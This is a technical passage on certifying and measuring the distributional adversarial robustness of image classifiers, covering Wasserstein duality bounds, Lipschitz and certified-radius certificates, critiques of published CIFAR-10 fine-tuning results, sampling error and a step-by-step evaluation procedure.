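The certificate of Sinha and colleagues uses the price γ from their training objective. The penalised loss $\phi_\gamma(x,y)$ is the highest value that the loss minus γ times the transport cost can reach for any altered version of the image. It follows that no altered image $x'$ has a loss above $\phi_\gamma(x,y)+\gamma c(x',x)$. Averaging this inequality over the moves that produce a distribution Q gives

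$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma],$$

because the average cost of reaching any Q in the ball is at most ρ. When the cost is the squared distance, ρ is the squared radius ε². The bound holds for any loss and any γ of zero or more. For a continuous loss and cost, the duality formula adds that the best γ makes the bound exact:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]\big\}.$$

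A constructed example with two test images shows how this works. The model is a linear two-class classifier whose score changes by at most 10 per unit of Euclidean distance. The loss is logistic, and γ is 25.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in favour of the correct class | 1 | 3 | |
| Loss before the move | 0.313 | 0.049 | 0.181 |
| Distance of the best penalised move | 0.100 | 0.010 | |
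| Loss after the move | 0.693 | 0.054 | 0.373 |
| Penalised loss | 0.443 | 0.051 | 0.247 |

The squared distances average 0.00506, so a γ of 25 implies a radius of $\sqrt{0.00506}\approx0.071$. At that radius the certificate is 25 × 0.00506 + 0.247 = 0.373, which equals the average loss after the moves. The moves are one possible attack, and no attack within the radius can raise the average loss above the certificate, so 0.373 is the exact worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues also describe their bound as tight at the radius that training achieves.

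The same γ also gives a valid but looser certificate at other radii. At ε = 0.1 it gives 25 × 0.01 + 0.247 = 0.497, whereas the best γ, about 21, gives the exact value of 0.487. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore try several values of γ and keep the lowest bound.

#### When the inner search is reliable

The certificate requires the true maximum inside $\phi_\gamma$, which gradient ascent can find if γ is large enough relative to the smoothness of the loss. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction, and the penalty has to curve downwards by more. For a cost whose curvature is at least 1, Sinha and colleagues give the condition γ ≥ L, and strict inequality makes the peak sharp enough for fast convergence. The plain squared distance has a curvature of 2, so any γ above L/2 is enough. In the example,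 L is 10²/4 = 25, so the threshold is 12.5.

Smoothness also limits the damage from stopping the search early. With the squared distance as the cost, if the penalised loss still has a gradient of length g where the search stops, its true maximum is at most

$$\frac{g^2}{2(2\gamma-L)}$$

above the value found. For a g of 0.5 in the example, this is 0.25/50 = 0.005. Adding this amount to each image's penalised loss turns the output of an unfinished search back into a certificate.

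Even for a network with smooth activations, the evaluator needs a value for L that holds at every point the search could reach. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each training point, which they call an approximate check. The loss may curve more sharply a short distance away, so passing this check does not prove that L holds throughout the search.

For deep networks, a provable L may be very large. If L were 10,000, γ would have to exceed 5,000, and at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 the term γε² alone would exceed 1,250. Keeping that term below 0.2 would require a budget of about 0.006. A larger γ also shrinks the implied radius. At the peak, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so an image moves by the length of the loss gradient divided by 2γ.

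#### From the test sample to the population

The inequality so far covers distributions near the test sample. Sinha and colleagues also certify the loss near the population from which the data came, and this needs an allowance for sampling error. If the evaluator fixes γ in advance and uses n test images that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. When the penalised loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − τ, its population average exceeds the sample average by no more than

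$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.012M. A certificate computed on training images needs a larger allowance because the weights were fitted to those images.

This formula only estimates the average of one number per image, so it does not depend on the number of pixels, unlike the guarantees of Bai and colleagues for unseen data. Its weak point is M, because cross-entropy has no general upper limit. If the best provable M is 10, the allowance is 0.12, which is substantial for a loss bound.

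#### What the loss bound implies for accuracy

A certified bound on the loss limits accuracy only indirectly, because it must be divided by log 2 to give the maximum error rate. For the two-image example at an ε of 0.1, the error rate is at most 0.487/0.693 ≈ 70%, so accuracy is guaranteed to be at least about 30%.

The exact accuracy is easy to calculate here because the model is linear. The first image is a distance of 0.1 from being misclassified, and the second is 0.3. An order-2 attacker can move all of the first image's weight and a ninth of the second's, which leaves an accuracy of 44.4%. The certificate is 14 points too low even though it gives the worst-case loss exactly. Part of the gap exists because the worst-case loss includes losses on correct answers.

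### Lipschitz certificates

At order 1, there is a simpler way to use the same duality. Let L now stand for the greatest rate at which the loss itself can rise per unit of distance, its Lipschitz constant. If the cost is the plain distance and γ equals L, no move pays for itself, so the penalised loss equals the ordinary loss and the certificate becomes

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+L\varepsilon.$$

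It also covers order 2 and order infinity at the same ε.

The bound can be loose because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere, even far from the data. Le and colleagues give an example in the February 2026 version of their paper. The loss at a number x is |x| up to a distance of 1 from zero, and it rises half as fast beyond that. The only data point is at 2. Here L is 1, so the certificate allows a rise of ε, but the true worst-case rise is ε/2. Setting γ to 1/2 in the duality formula gives this exact value, because the steeper slope near zero doesn't help an attacker who starts at 2.

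For image classifiers, one image can make the certificate useless. Suppose a network gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.9, and changing the image by 2/255 makes the network misclassify it. The loss rises from 0.105 to at least log 2 (0.693), so the loss's Lipschitz constant L is at least 75. At a budget of 8/255, the certificate then adds at least 2.35 to the average loss, which is more than three times log 2, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy.

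That 2026 version aims for tighter values of L. Each on-off pattern D of a ReLU network's units has its own matrix of slopes $J_D$, which the layers' weights determine. Le and colleagues take the largest slope over all patterns that some input can produce:

$$L=2^{1/s}\max_D\lVert J_D\rVert_{r\to s},\qquad \frac1r+\frac1s=1.$$

Here r is the ground norm, and the matrix norm is the largest change in the scores, measured in norm s, per unit change in the input. This avoids multiplying the worst cases of separate layers, which may never occur for the same input. But there are usually far too many patterns to check. Checking only the test images' patterns is much faster, but it can miss the steepest one, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

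The paper also gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It has the same form as the certificate, with a slope that is smaller or, under a stated condition, equal. The attack behind this bound moves a tiny share of the probability weight very far in the direction where the loss rises fastest. This attack is impossible for images because pixel values have a limited range, so the result does not show that the certificate is tight for them. Le and colleagues illustrate matching bounds on a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units.

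Some of the printed statements need correction before anyone uses them:

- The factor $2^{1/s}$ should apparently be $2^{1/r}$. The two agree for the Euclidean norm. For the largest-pixel-change norm the printed factor is 2 where 1 is enough, so the bound is valid but twice as large as necessary. For the sum of absolute changes the factor is too small. With a single input x and scores of x and −x, the loss can rise at a rate close to 2, but the formula gives 1.
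- The theorem includes the DLR loss, for which it cannot hold. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 divides L by 1,000 but leaves the DLR loss unchanged on every input.
- The lower bound for smooth networks cannot hold at every budget. If a network's scores have a limit, so does its cross-entropy, whereas the stated bound grows without limit as ε increases.

The upper bound for cross-entropy still holds in the Euclidean and largest-pixel-change norms. The October 2026 version drops these certificates, and its two main theorems are about how worst-case loss can misrank models.

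### Certified radii in the knapsack

A lower bound on accuracy is more useful when it isn't derived from the loss. Many per-example methods can prove that a model makes no error within some distance of an image. This distance, the certified radius, is never greater than the true distance to error. If the evaluator uses certified radii instead of true distances in the knapsack calculation, the calculation never overestimates how much of the budget a move uses. The calculated attacker is therefore at least as strong as any real one, and the resulting accuracy is a valid lower bound.

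Model A, the invented classifier with ten test inputs, shows how much the accuracy bound depends on the quality of the radii. Suppose each certified radius is 80% of the true distance. In units of (1/255)², the squared radii of the first eight inputs add up to 484.48, which leaves 155.52 of the order-2 budget of 640. Moving the ninth input, with a radius of 19.2, would take 368.64. The attacker can move 155.52/368.64 = 0.422 of it, which gives an error rate of 8.422/10 and an accuracy bound of 15.8%. If the radii are only half the true distances, all ten squared radii add up to 558.25, which is within the budget, so the bound is 0%.

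| Distances used for model A, budget 8/255 | Per-example | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distances | 60% | 23.6% | 12.9% |
| Radii at 80% of the true distances | 40% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Radii at 50% of the true distances | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Radii at half the true distances still certify 30% per-example accuracy, but they give no useful bound for either shared budget. At order 2, the bound reaches zero once the radii fall to about 53.5% of the true distances.

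An attack that overestimates every distance by 10% gives model A an order-2 accuracy of 27.0%. Proven radii equal to 80% of the true distances give a lower bound of 15.8%, so the true value is between 15.8% and 27.0%. The width of this range depends on both the attack and the proven radii, so a wide range doesn't show which of them is weak.

#### Using certificates for a single radius

A per-example certificate may come only as a percentage of images certified at one radius R. That is still enough for a bound. To cause an error on a certified image, the attacker has to move it at least R, and the budget allows this for at most $(\varepsilon/R)^p$ of the weight. With $a_R$ for the certified share,

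$$A_p(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;a_R-\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\Big)^p.$$

If a certificate covers 60% of the images at a radius of 8/255, order-2 accuracy is at least 35% at a budget of 4/255. At a budget of 8/255, the bound is below zero and gives no information. A certificate for 45% of the images at a radius of 16/255 would guarantee at least 20% at that budget. Certifying fewer images at a larger radius can therefore be better for a shared budget.

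Many verification methods return yes or no for a given radius. The evaluator can use bisection to find the largest radius at which the proof succeeds for each image, and the search can extend well beyond ε.

The sampling allowance is also easier for accuracy, since an error counts as 1 at most. For a penalty t fixed in advance and certified radii $r_i$, the order-p error rate near the population is, with probability at least 1 − τ, no more than

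$$t\,\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-t\,r_i^{\,p})+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points.

#### Where the radii come from

Bai and colleagues list several sources of per-example certificates. Exact solvers can search a network's on-off patterns, but the computation required limits them to small networks. Linear and semidefinite relaxations replace the set of the network's possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to analyse, so if the larger set contains no error, the original contains none either.

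Dividing an image's score gap by a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius. If the correct class scores at least 2 higher than every other class, and no such gap can shrink by more than 100 per unit of distance, then no perturbation smaller than 2/100 = 0.02, or 5.1/255, can change the prediction. Each image's radius depends on its own score gap, so one image close to an error doesn't shrink the radii of the others.

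Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Its certificates apply to this smoothed classifier, so the attack has to target it as well. The certificates also depend on random draws and hold only with a stated confidence. If each of 10,000 certificates may fail with probability 0.1%, the evaluator should expect up to ten failures, unless each certificate uses a stricter confidence level.

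The certified radii must use the same ground norm as the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest pixel change. That is too small to help much against a budget of 8/255.

Certificates are also a good test of the code. If an attack finds a misclassified input within an image's certified radius, one of the two results must be wrong. Likely causes are mismatched norms, mismatched pixel scaling, or an attack on the original classifier when the certificate is for a smoothed one. Comparing the distances image by image reveals these mistakes even when the overall accuracies look plausible.

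### Fast estimates that are not certificates

Bai and colleagues offer a much cheaper lower figure, which they describe as a certified bound. It needs only the losses on the unaltered images, their gradients and one attack step. Let A be the clean accuracy, C the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. For a small budget, the worst-case average loss rises by about εΥ, where Υ is the sensitivity from the gradient attack. If every new error raises the loss by W − C, then

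$$A_p(\varepsilon)\;\gtrsim\;A-\frac{\varepsilon\,\Upsilon}{W-C}.$$

For example, with a clean accuracy of 90%, a Υ of 15, and an average ReDLR loss of −0.667 on correct answers and 0 on errors, the formula gives 81.2% at 1/255 and 19.4% at 8/255. A second version uses the average loss after a single attack step instead of the straight line, and Bai and colleagues keep the lower of the two results.

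The calculation took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds for 100 images, depending on the architecture. It was about 360 times as fast as AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 and about 1,600 times as fast on a WideResNet-70-16. These times include computing the accuracy after the single attack step, which is an upper bound as long as the altered images are valid and within the budget.

The lower figure can fail because an attacker can cause errors that add less loss than average. Suppose a model gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.52 in a two-class problem. Reducing it to 0.48 causes an error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.08, probably far less than W − C. An attack that concentrates on such images can cause many more errors than the formula predicts for the same rise in loss.

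The theorem excludes this by assuming that attacks hardly change the distribution of images within the correct group or within the misclassified group. Bai and colleagues interpret this assumption to mean that the classes are well separated, so small attacks rarely succeed. Taken literally, the condition is too strong even for harmless attacks, because moving every image by ε/2 without changing any prediction shifts both groups by an amount proportional to ε.

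The result is also asymptotic, and the limit as ε approaches zero is not very informative for a finite test set. Each correctly classified image is some positive distance from an error, so at any order above 1, the fall in accuracy eventually shrinks faster than ε. Any downward-sloping line that starts at the clean accuracy therefore satisfies the theorem at small enough budgets. The theorem does not establish how small the budget has to be for a particular network.

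Experiments confirm that a per-example budget of 8/255 can be too large for the lower bound to hold. Bai and colleagues compared the formulas with attack results on all 60 RobustBench networks then available for the largest-pixel-change norm. At that budget, the computed lower bound exceeded the accuracy under attack for some networks.

The figures looked reliable at smaller budgets, but the order-2 comparison is weaker evidence than the per-example one. The order-2 comparison took its reference from the gradient attack, which overstated the ResNet-18's accuracy by at least nine points at 4/255, so a lower figure could fall below that reference and still be above the true accuracy. The gap between the lower and upper figures also varied considerably across networks.

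Bai and colleagues suggest estimating the worst-case loss more accurately, which takes more computation. An estimate from an attack is never higher than the true worst-case loss, so any error makes the lower figure in the formula too high. A stronger attack reduces this error, but the estimate is still not a proof. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their results are valid for small attacks and that some users may apply them outside that range. The formulas are still useful for screening many checkpoints at small attack budgets before running full attacks on the promising ones.

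## Comparing models and reporting the result

A claim that one training method gives more robust models than another relies on the difference between two accuracies under attack, but the attack may overstate one accuracy more than the other. A 2025 experiment by Bai and colleagues illustrates this problem because they used both kinds of attack to test the same networks before and after distributional training.

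### Fine-tuning five networks for a shared budget

Bai and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for another 20 epochs each (passes through the training set) against an order-2 attack. They used only the 50,000 original training images, although some of the networks had previously been trained on millions of synthetic ones.

Their loss extends TRADES, which penalises changes in a network's output near each image. In 2023, Bai and colleagues had restated a general objective by Bui and colleagues that includes TRADES as a special case:

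$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\,\sup_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, π pairs each original image x with an altered image x′, and β sets the weight of the second term, which compares the outputs for x and x′. At order infinity, every x′ must lie within ε of its own x, and the objective is TRADES. At order 2, only the root mean square of the distances must be within ε.

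In each training step, the ReDLR attack perturbs a batch of images within a budget based on the batch's sensitivity, and the network then trains on the perturbed images. The attack maximises ReDLR rather than the second term, so it only approximates the supremum in the formula.

The table gives the results for two of the networks at 8/255, along with their clean accuracy before fine-tuning.

| Network | Clean, before | Per-example, before and after | Order 2, before and after |
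|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (TRADES) | 84.92% | 57.05% → 59.99% (+2.94) | 42.99% → 50.53% (+7.54) |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 89.48% | 66.44% → 63.39% (−3.05) | 50.99% → 52.14% (+1.15) |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the extra training improves distributional robustness while maintaining per-example robustness. They report smaller gains for networks first trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Both scores rose for the TRADES network, which fits the main conclusion, but the Gowal network fits less well because it lost more per-example accuracy than it gained at order 2.

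Clean accuracy matters here because robust accuracy can rise either when the model classifies more unaltered images correctly or when it loses fewer correct answers under attack. The order-2 attack originally lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by 41.93 points. If that drop had stayed the same, an order-2 accuracy of 50.53% would have required a clean accuracy of 92.46%, an implausible jump for 20 epochs on the same images. Most of the gain must therefore come from a smaller measured drop under attack.

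### Rankings under the two measures

Before fine-tuning, the five networks ranked in the same order by per-example accuracy and by order-2 accuracy, with the TRADES network last. After fine-tuning, the two rankings differed. Fine-tuning also brought some networks much closer together. The Gowal network's lead over the TRADES network shrank from 9.39 to 3.40 points in per-example accuracy and from 8.00 to 1.61 points in order-2 accuracy.

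The choice of measure matters even more when comparing a fine-tuned network with an unmodified one. The fine-tuned Gowal network and the original network by Wang and colleagues both have an order-2 accuracy of about 52.1%, but under the per-example attack the Wang network is 7.2 points more accurate (70.62% against 63.39%).

A stronger attack can also change how models rank. Le and colleagues published enough results to compare seven CIFAR-10 networks. For each network, the table lists the lowest per-example accuracy they found, the order-2 accuracy under the Wasserstein gradient attack, and the order-2 accuracy under their own search with optimised weights.

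| Network | Per-example | Order 2, gradient attack | Order 2, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, larger | 73.82% | 58.72% | 42.57% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller | 71.72% | 56.80% | 39.47% |
| Wang and colleagues, larger | 70.84% | 55.57% | 38.32% |
| Cui and colleagues | 67.84% | 50.96% | 35.17% |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller | 67.46% | 52.34% | 34.73% |
| Xu and colleagues | 65.84% | 52.38% | 40.76% |
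| ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% |

The per-example ranking and the ranking under the new search differ only in the position of the Xu network, which rises from sixth to second. This reverses four of the 21 pairs, and all four reversals are doubtful because the new search performs poorly on this network. The per-example score predicts the order-2 ranking of the other six networks perfectly. However, six networks with similar training are a small sample, and distributional training is meant to change this relationship.

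The Cui network and the smaller Wang network are two of the five that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the Wang network is 1.38 points more accurate under the gradient attack, but the Cui network is 0.44 points more accurate under the new search. The gradient attack overstated the Wang network's order-2 accuracy by at least 17.6 points and the Cui network's by at least 15.8. The attack's error can evidently differ by almost two points between networks of the same architecture, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

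### Testing with the attack used in training

The order-2 test of the fine-tuned networks uses an attack from the same family as the one used in their training. Both attacks use the ReDLR loss, take 20 steps and divide the budget according to gradient size. Training against such an attack can raise the score by moving errors farther from the images. It can also raise the score by changing the gradients near the images so that this attack finds fewer of the remaining errors. The published test cannot separate these effects.

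The TRADES network gained 7.54 points, less than half the error that the new search found in the gradient attack on the Cui and Wang networks. The whole gain could therefore come from a weaker attack. Some evidence against this is that the network also improved on the per-example test, which uses a different loss from the training attack. But that improvement is smaller than the test's known error on the original network, and Bai and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for the fine-tuned network.

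The Gowal network's result is harder to accept. A model can lose per-example accuracy and gain order-2 accuracy, as the constructed models A and C show, but only if its errors beyond 8/255 move much farther away. If clean accuracy stayed at 89.48%, distances to error were spread evenly and AutoAttack accuracy fell by the same 3.05 points as the published score, the rough formula for such distances would predict a fall of about 4.5 points at order 2. The result is a rise of 1.15 points. Training may well have moved the distant errors, since it is meant to, but the rise is weak evidence because it is smaller than the difference in the gradient attack's error between the Cui and Wang networks.

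A retest should run the new search on every network before and after fine-tuning, add candidates from other attacks and optimise the weights again. If the TRADES network still gains several points, its improvement is not specific to the training attack, but if the gain disappears, fine-tuning mostly made the network resistant to that attack. Le and colleagues' search took 13 and 14 minutes on the Cui and Wang networks respectively with one H100 GPU, so testing all ten versions should take a few hours. Le and colleagues tested only the original versions of these two networks, and no retest of the fine-tuned ones appears to have been published by October 2026.

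Even a successful retest would not show whether the distributional loss caused the gain. The fine-tuned networks also had 20 more epochs of training, and the experiment has no control networks trained for those epochs with an ordinary per-example loss. Such a control would also help explain why the Gowal network lost accuracy. Its original training used extra images, so further training on the 50,000 original ones might have lowered its per-example accuracy under any loss.

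### Matching budgets and baselines

A fair comparison tests every model with the same ground norm, order and radius. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) holds most of these settings constant while comparing a new distributional method with two earlier ones and ordinary adversarial training. In training, all four methods used the largest-pixel-change norm, a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. However, the test was a ten-step PGD attack, so the comparison concerns per-example robustness and shows little about robustness when examples share a budget.

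In the same paper, some models' loss under attack on the test set began to rise sharply during 200 epochs of training, a problem called robust overfitting. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last one could therefore produce a gap that their objectives did not cause. The evaluator should use the same rule to select every model's checkpoint and apply it to images outside the test set.

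Models trained with the same budget are not always equally well tuned for an order-2 attack. An order-2 attacker with a budget of 8/255 often causes errors by moving images about 17/255. Per-example training at 12/255 or 16/255 covers some of the changes above 8/255, which training at 8/255 leaves out. Before crediting the distributional objective for better robustness, the evaluator should train per-example baselines at several radii and keep the one with the best order-2 accuracy on held-out images. The distributional method should get the same number of tuning trials.

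#### Converting penalties to radii

Two models trained with the same transport penalty γ can have different measured radii, so matching γ does not guarantee matching budgets. If one model's measured radius is 0.3 in the Euclidean norm and another's training radius is 0.5, testing both at 0.3 and at 0.5 shows whether either model is better only at its own training radius.

The measured radius also depends on how well the attacker searches. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that useful values of γ are far below the level at which the search has a single peak. Gradient ascent can then stop at different local peaks for different images and move them wastefully. They measure the waste by the Monge gap,

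$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lVert x-T(x)\rVert^2\big]-W_2^2\big(P,T_\#P\big),$$

where T(x) is the altered version of x and $T_\#P$ is the distribution of all the altered points. The gap is the average squared distance that the attack records minus the least cost of producing the same distribution.

Suppose two points with the same label lie three units apart, and an attack moves each of them two units towards the other. The average squared distance moved is 4, which would give a radius of 2. If the points swap destinations, the attack produces the same two altered points but each moves only one unit, so the true radius is 1 and the Monge gap is 4 − 1 = 3. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the penalised attacker falls short of the best possible result by at least γ times the gap. One of their remedies alternates gradient ascent with a step that reassigns the altered points to the originals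 to minimise the average squared distance.

A simple check can rule out such waste for image attacks at the usual budgets. If every original is at least twice as far from any other image with the same label as from its own altered copy, no reassignment can reduce the recorded distance. That distance is then the true Wasserstein distance, so the evaluator doesn't need an optimal transport solver.

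### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample, so another 10,000 images would give a slightly different accuracy. For a per-example attack, the standard error at accuracy A with n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, it is 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about one point in each direction.

When two models face the same images, the evaluator can estimate their difference more precisely by comparing them image by image. Let g be the share of images on which only the new model survives the attack, and l the share on which only the old one does. The difference in accuracy is g − l, with a standard error of

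$$\sqrt{\frac{g+l-(g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

The TRADES network's per-example gain, g − l, is 2.94 points. If 6% of the images changed from failure to success and 3.06% changed the other way, the standard error is 0.30 points. Even if as many images as possible changed in each direction, the standard error would be 0.91 points. The gain is more than three times that, so chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it.

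#### When the images share a budget

The formulas above assume that each image's result is independent of the others. This assumption fails under a shared budget, because an extra image close to an error uses little of the budget and leaves more for an image farther away. The evaluator should therefore draw 10,000 images at random with replacement from the test set, recalculate the whole attack on them, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting accuracies estimates the standard error. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same draw for both each time and record the difference in accuracy.

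Resampling takes little compute if the attack searches each image separately. The distances it finds don't depend on which images are drawn, so only the knapsack has to be solved again. The Wasserstein gradient attack has to run again from the start for each resample, because its steps depend on the gradients of the whole set. At up to 12 hours per run, even 100 repetitions would rarely be practical.

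The duality formula for the knapsack gives a faster estimate. With t for the best penalty and $d_i$ for each image's distance to error, the standard error is approximately the standard deviation of

$$v_i=\max\big(0,\,1-t\,d_i^{\,p}\big)$$

divided by $\sqrt n$. These values always lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate cannot exceed 0.5 points for 10,000 images. For the distances of model A at order 2, the standard deviation is 0.41. That gives a standard error of 13 points with its ten inputs, or 0.41 points with 10,000 inputs in the same proportions. For two models, the evaluator uses the standard deviation of the difference between their values on each image. Resampling is safer if many images have almost the same distance to error, because a small change in the sample can then shift t considerably.

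The Gowal network's order-2 gain of 1.15 points may be due to chance. As a rough guide, the paired formula for independent images gives a standard error from about 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on how many images changed in each direction. The TRADES network's gain of 7.54 points is far too large to be explained by sampling error, so the main doubt is about the attack.

Retraining a network with a different random seed can also change its accuracy, and Bai and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. Repeating the fine-tuning three to five times would give at least a rough idea of this variation. Choosing the best of several configurations on the test set also inflates the score. Bai and colleagues give results for eight configurations on each of four networks. If the measured accuracies of eight equally good models had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points,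 the best score would be 0.7 points too high on average. Models that share a test set have correlated errors, so the inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the configuration on separate validation images avoids it.

### A procedure for the evaluation

The following order lets later steps reuse earlier results and catches most mistakes before the expensive runs.

1. Write down the training objective, the ground norm, the order, the budget and whether labels may change. Convert any penalty to a radius.
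2. Choose the baselines. For a fine-tuned model, include the original network and a control with the same extra training on a per-example loss. Select all settings and checkpoints on validation images.
3. Measure clean accuracy and run the cheap checks for hidden gradients and unfinished searches.
4. Run per-example attacks at radii from ε/4 to 3ε, with AutoAttack at ε, and pool the errors they find.
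5. Search for the nearest error to every correctly classified image, without stopping at ε. At least one search should use a different loss and different step sizes from the training attack.
6. Combine the errors from all the searches, shorten the moves by bisection and solve the knapsack at orders 1 and 2. Repeat this with a cap on the change to each image.
7. Save the altered images in the format the attacker would have to use, reload them and run the model again. Recalculate every distance and the total transport cost from the saved files, then solve the knapsack again if rounding has changed them.
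8. Calculate a lower bound from certified radii in the same norm. If no certificate is available, state that the bound is 0%.
9. Estimate the sampling error by resampling, with the same draws for all models, and repeat the training if the budget allows.
10. Publish each image's shortest known distance to error, with a marker for images on which every search failed. For 10,000 images this is a file of about 100 kilobytes, and it lets other researchers calculate upper bounds at any order and budget or add shorter distances later.

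The results table should state which attack produced each number. The example below uses the published figures for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and marks the values an evaluator would still have to measure.

| Item | Example: CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Training objective | Per-example adversarial training |
| Threat tested | White-box; largest pixel change; budget 8/255; labels fixed; 10,000 test images |
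| Clean accuracy | 84.59% |
| Per-example accuracy | 79.25% at 2/255 and 72.74% at 4/255 (50-step PGD); 55.54% at 8/255 (AutoAttack); larger radii still to be measured |
| Order-2 accuracy | At most 25.19% (new search, optimised weights) |
| Order-1 accuracy | At most 12.89% (new search, optimised weights) |
| Sampling error | About 0.5 points or less for each accuracy |
| Sizes of the changes | No more than 32/255 for any image; median and 95th percentile still to be measured |
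| Verified transport cost | Limit of 8/255 at each order; cost of the saved images still to be measured |
| Lower bound | 0%, as no certificate is available |
| Computing time | 4 minutes for the new search and 104 minutes for AutoAttack, on one H100 GPU |
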